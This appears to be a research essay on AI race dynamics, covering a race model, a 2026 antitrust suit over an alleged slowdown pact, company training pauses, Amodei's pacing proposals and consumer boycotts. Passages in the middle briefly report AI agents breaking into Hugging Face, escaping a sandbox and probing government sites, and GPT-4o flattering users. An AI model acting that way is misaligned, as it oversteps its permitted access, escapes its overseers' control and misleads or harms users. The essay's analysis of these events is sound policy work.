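In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that becomes slightly less cautious is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. With two teams, each wins half the time, so its carelessness matters in half of all races, compared with a fifth when there are five teams. The extra chance of winning is the same with five teams, but the expected loss from carelessness is much smaller, so each team takes more risks. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice, caution equals the range of skill divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a maximum of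 1.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case where skill varies between 0 and 1, just as caution does.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

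The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about where they stand. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind could lose its lead by being careful. Public benchmarks could have this effect because they show AI companies how far ahead or behind they are.

Adding teams can reduce the risk. If skill varies between 0 and 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

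The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the model leaves out nearly everything about real companies, including their customers. Demand could make the race more dangerous by keeping more teams funded. It could also reward caution, since a hospital won't keep paying for an AI system that deletes patient records. But customers can only punish failures they notice and survive, so demand gives companies a much stronger reason to prevent deleted records than to prevent a catastrophe.

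### The subscribers' lawsuit

Rivals in such a race could all gain by agreeing to be more careful. In September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement. The subscribers argue that a coordinated slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

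The alleged deal took shape largely in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all responded in agreement that day. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between companies, but Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. The complaint in Buist v. Anthropic relies on public statements like these, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed to slow down, because competitors who separately reach the same decision don't violate the Sherman Act. No court had certified the class by 3 October, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged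 AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption. But slowing down alone is the most expensive kind of restraint for a company, because its customers can leave. The complaint itself cites a July statement by AI company employees about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

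A safety justification might not help the companies much in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price because, the society argued, cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad, leaving exceptions to Congress. Congress may not grant one for AI. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. His worry that they would use it to stifle competition is reasonable, since outsiders could struggle to tell a pact to delay dangerous models from one to protect profits.

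### Do customers really drive the race?

One could object that investors and governments matter far more than people with $20 subscriptions. OpenAI's finances support this. Of every $100 it spent in the third quarter, about $48 came from customers. If consumers still supply 70% of its revenue and a tenth of them cancelled, OpenAI would lose just over $3 of that $48. Investors could easily replace it.

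Whether investors would want to depends on why the customers left. They put up the other $52 because they expect sales to grow, and a fall in subscriptions might make them doubt that. Consumers therefore have more influence over investment than you would expect from what they pay, but only if enough of them act together for investors to notice. The objection is weaker for Anthropic, where customers covered nearly all the operating costs, though most of that money came from businesses in 2025.

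Governments have reasons to want advanced AI that don't depend on sales. A government that wanted AI for its army could pay for it even if every consumer cancelled their subscription. President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, and his administration wants American companies to stay ahead. Voters seem less keen on competing with China. Slightly fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll called it a highly important goal for AI policy, far fewer than said the same about keeping AI under human control.

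For now, however, private money pays for most frontier AI development in the United States, and the government affects the race mainly by declining to restrain it. A rule that applied to every American company would remove much of the cost of slowing down, because no domestic rival could offer customers a newer model. Customers could still turn to a Chinese company, so the rule would work better if China adopted something similar.

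## What restraint has been achieved, and what buyers did

No American law yet slows every AI company at once, so in 2026 the companies mostly held back one at a time. A company that withholds a finished model can lose customers to a rival the same day. If it pauses training instead, it keeps selling its current models, and the pause hurts its business months later, when its next model is late. If the whole field slowed down together, no company would lose customers to a more advanced rival, though all would wait longer for new products to sell.

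### The pauses and delays of 2026

| Date | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | No general release planned |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September (announced) | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November |
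| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to a limited group of organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems first. They got up to $100 million of free use and would pay after that, so Anthropic gave up only part of the market.

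OpenAI first slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In early August it also said it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in its coming Astra model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It gave both reasons for slowing down in its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks, and moved resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI began to release Astra less than three weeks after the statement.

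The September pause followed another agent's escape from its sandbox. It affected only internal work, and ChatGPT and the service for business developers ran as usual, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one, which may have been a bigger loss than the 11 days. Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

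OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra affected customers more directly, because the model was nearly ready to sell. It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Anthropic's November delay applied to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, so there was no finished product to withhold. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) nevertheless treats it as a delay to a release. Customers could still buy all of Anthropic's current models, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company used the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and said it would wait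 longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Customers would notice the separate pause on general releases, which Amodei disclosed in the same essay.

The government imposed some of the year's restraint. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in early summer, and the government made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

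### What the delays cost, and what they bought

Nobody outside the companies knows how many sales they lost because of these decisions. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead. Any loss is hard to see in its accounts, since revenue rose by about 47% in the quarter that began in July, though it might have risen faster without the restraint.

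OpenAI's case is more suggestive. Its annualised revenue hardly changed in the two months after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so the delay may have slowed its growth. But rivals released strong models in the same period, and OpenAI was short of chips as well as new products. In September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. It turned those customers away because it lacked chips, not out of caution. A company in that position could even gain sales in the short run by pausing training, if it used the idle chips to serve the customers it had been turning away.

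Delaying a model can be expensive even if the company releases it later. Suppose a new model brings in an extra $2 billion a month for as long as it is the best available, and a rival will overtake it three months after the planned release date. Releasing it on time would earn an extra $6 billion, and releasing it six weeks late would earn $3 billion. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

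Investors didn't seem worried about Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise of $14.57 a share made each co-founder about $3.5 billion richer on paper. One day's rise doesn't show that the market rewards caution, because many things affect a share price. One may have been a rumour, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption.

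The resulting delay to dangerous capabilities will probably be short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that his team's model gives a median delay of two to three days, which the team thinks is slightly too low.

A six-week delay can shrink this much because research continues while the training run is paused. For example, if methods become 2.5 times as efficient each year, six weeks of work makes them about 11% more efficient. A run that would have taken 100 days then takes 90, so the company recovers ten of the 42 days it lost. It can also keep improving its existing models. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on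 later stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, though the evaluators now working inside the company might be able to.

If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if the next model arrived on schedule.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which later reached 1,386 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. They warned that automating AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

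They didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. That option would require a way to check that every company is slowing down, since no company would want to rely on a competitor's word.

These employees gave up very little by signing, so the letter is weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice. It is better evidence about the trap the race model describes, because people at rival companies, including some who set their companies' plans, publicly agreed that they might need to slow down and that competition makes it hard to do so alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supported the idea in a comment on the letter but said that it would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

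### Amodei's proposals

Amodei set out a fuller plan in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. He thought talk of a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

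In November Amodei proposed American legislation to go with it. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to independent testing, and give the evaluators access. The government could block the training or release of models whose safety measures were inadequate for their abilities. To limit recursive self-improvement, Amodei also wants to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

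| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Each estimate assumes that companies keep to the waiting period for every new model. The total delay can exceed a single wait because the delays add up over several generations. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the delays don't add up fully because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimate, too, relies on the AI Futures Project's model, so the similar results aren't independent confirmation. By these figures, the waiting period would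 not provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. Lifland is more positive about the wait, partly because it lets a company practise. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would achieve more than the six-week delay in pretraining.

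### China, competition law and self-interest

The usual objection to any slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei himself raises it against a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If a waiting period delays American companies by five months and Chinese companies don't slow down, it would use up most of a six-month lead but less than half of a twelve-month one. He thinks the United States can spare that time, especially if it tightens controls on chip exports, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

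Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He believes making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than any lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Their disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. The American lead may be enough if alignment needs one more year, but any likely lead would be too short if it needs ten.

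An agreement may be possible. In September President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, though Trump said afterwards that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

Competition law makes voluntary agreements risky even among American companies, as the subscribers' lawsuit shows. A statutory waiting period would avoid much of this problem because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

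Parts of the plan don't suit Anthropic especially well, though critics call it regulatory capture. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the new rules to protect companies from being sued. A company using regulation to protect itself would normally want the opposite. The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, since a follower could use the time to catch up. But Anthropic's own trial is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone.

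### When customers pushed back

Customers have got an AI company to reverse a decision within days, though the decision wasn't about pausing AI development. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warm manner, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. By the next day Sam Altman had promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, who had access again within a week.

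GPT-4o was arguably the less safe product. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, and it had tried to reduce this tendency in GPT-5. Later that August, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. But customers' reaction to GPT-5 isn't clear evidence that they objected to caution, because OpenAI was also simplifying a confusing list of models, and a fault on launch day made GPT-5 seem worse than it was.

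The protest was loud but may not have been large. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so that could mean about 800,000 people. Users objected again, but this time OpenAI didn't give in. People probably mind losing a model they already use far more than they mind never getting one, so a company would find it easier to withhold a model than to withdraw it after release.

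A campaign called QuitGPT tried to use customers' spending more deliberately. It began in early 2026, mainly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given money to a pro-Trump political group and because US immigration authorities were using a tool built on an OpenAI model. It grew much larger at the end of February, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons and OpenAI then signed its own Pentagon deal.

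On 28 February, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. Downloads of Claude rose by about 50% that day, and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance.

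The organisers claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part, but they included people who had signed up or shared a message without cancelling. OpenAI had about 50 million paying subscribers at the time, so it would have lost about 3% of them even if all 1.5 million had been subscribers and had cancelled. A jump in one day's removals is also weak evidence of how many people stayed away.

These consumers rewarded restraint. Anthropic had refused a powerful customer on principle, and people could support that decision by switching to a similar product in a few minutes. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, punished the same decision by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain.

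But the restraint concerned how the military could use AI, and it didn't make Claude any worse for the people who switched. We can't tell from their choice whether they would accept a weaker model from a company that paused training. The boycott also moved money from one frontier company to another, so subscribers who left OpenAI for Anthropic were still helping to pay for more capable models. The campaign could therefore change a company's policy without slowing the field.

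### Cigarettes, modified food and spray cans

Buyers have abandoned some products after warnings about them but kept buying others for decades, most famously cigarettes. Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in January 1964. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965. The number of cigarettes sold in the country kept growing until around 1981, partly because the population grew.

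Most of the harm from smoking falls on the smoker, so smokers had a much stronger selfish reason to stop than AI customers have. But the harm usually came decades later, no single cigarette made a noticeable difference, nicotine is addictive, and for a long time there was no good substitute. Filtered and "light" cigarettes reassured people without making smoking much safer. The share of adults who smoke has since fallen to little more than a tenth, with help from taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws that applied to every brand. When Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, no company had to fear that its rivals would keep advertising there.

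European shoppers gave up genetically modified food much faster. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes. It was cheaper than the ordinary kind, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans over the next few years. After a food scare in 1998, sales collapsed, and by the end of 1999 the big British chains had removed modified ingredients from their own brands. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops.

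Shoppers could easily reject modified food because ordinary tomatoes and soya were on the same shelf and tasted the same. They also believed that eating it would harm them. Scientific reviews have since found the approved foods as safe to eat as conventional ones, so neither boycotts nor strong sales prove whether a product is safe. European farmers kept feeding their animals imported modified soya, since shops didn't have to label the meat. Customers may likewise not know when a bank or hospital uses AI, which would leave them unable to react to it.

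Aerosol sprays are closest to AI in that the harm they threatened, like the harm from an AI catastrophe, would fall on everyone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans could damage the ozone layer. A person who gave up her hairspray did almost nothing to protect herself from that damage, yet American sales of these sprays fell steeply well before a federal ban took effect in late 1978. People could use a pump or a roll-on instead, and manufacturers could switch to other propellants that were often cheaper.

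The same people had heard the warning about CFCs but kept their refrigerators and car air conditioners, which also contained them. They had no convenient substitute for a refrigerator. By the mid-1980s, growth in these uses had brought world production of CFCs back to about its earlier peak. For many AI users today, giving up AI is more like giving up a refrigerator than giving up hairspray. The easy substitute is another company's AI, and switching to it does little to reduce the shared risk.

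CFC production fell for good only after governments agreed to limit it in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for replacements around 1980, because they would have cost more and nobody had to buy them. It resumed the search in 1986, when regulation began to look likely. The rules created a market for substitutes that buyers wouldn't otherwise have paid extra for.

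Amodei hopes for a similar effect from rules that block a powerful model until its safety measures catch up. CyberScoop reports that he prefers such rules to limits on computing power because they would give companies a reason to build safer technology. However, DuPont's chemists could test a new refrigerant in a laboratory before anyone relied on it, but researchers don't yet agree on how to test whether a superintelligence is safe.
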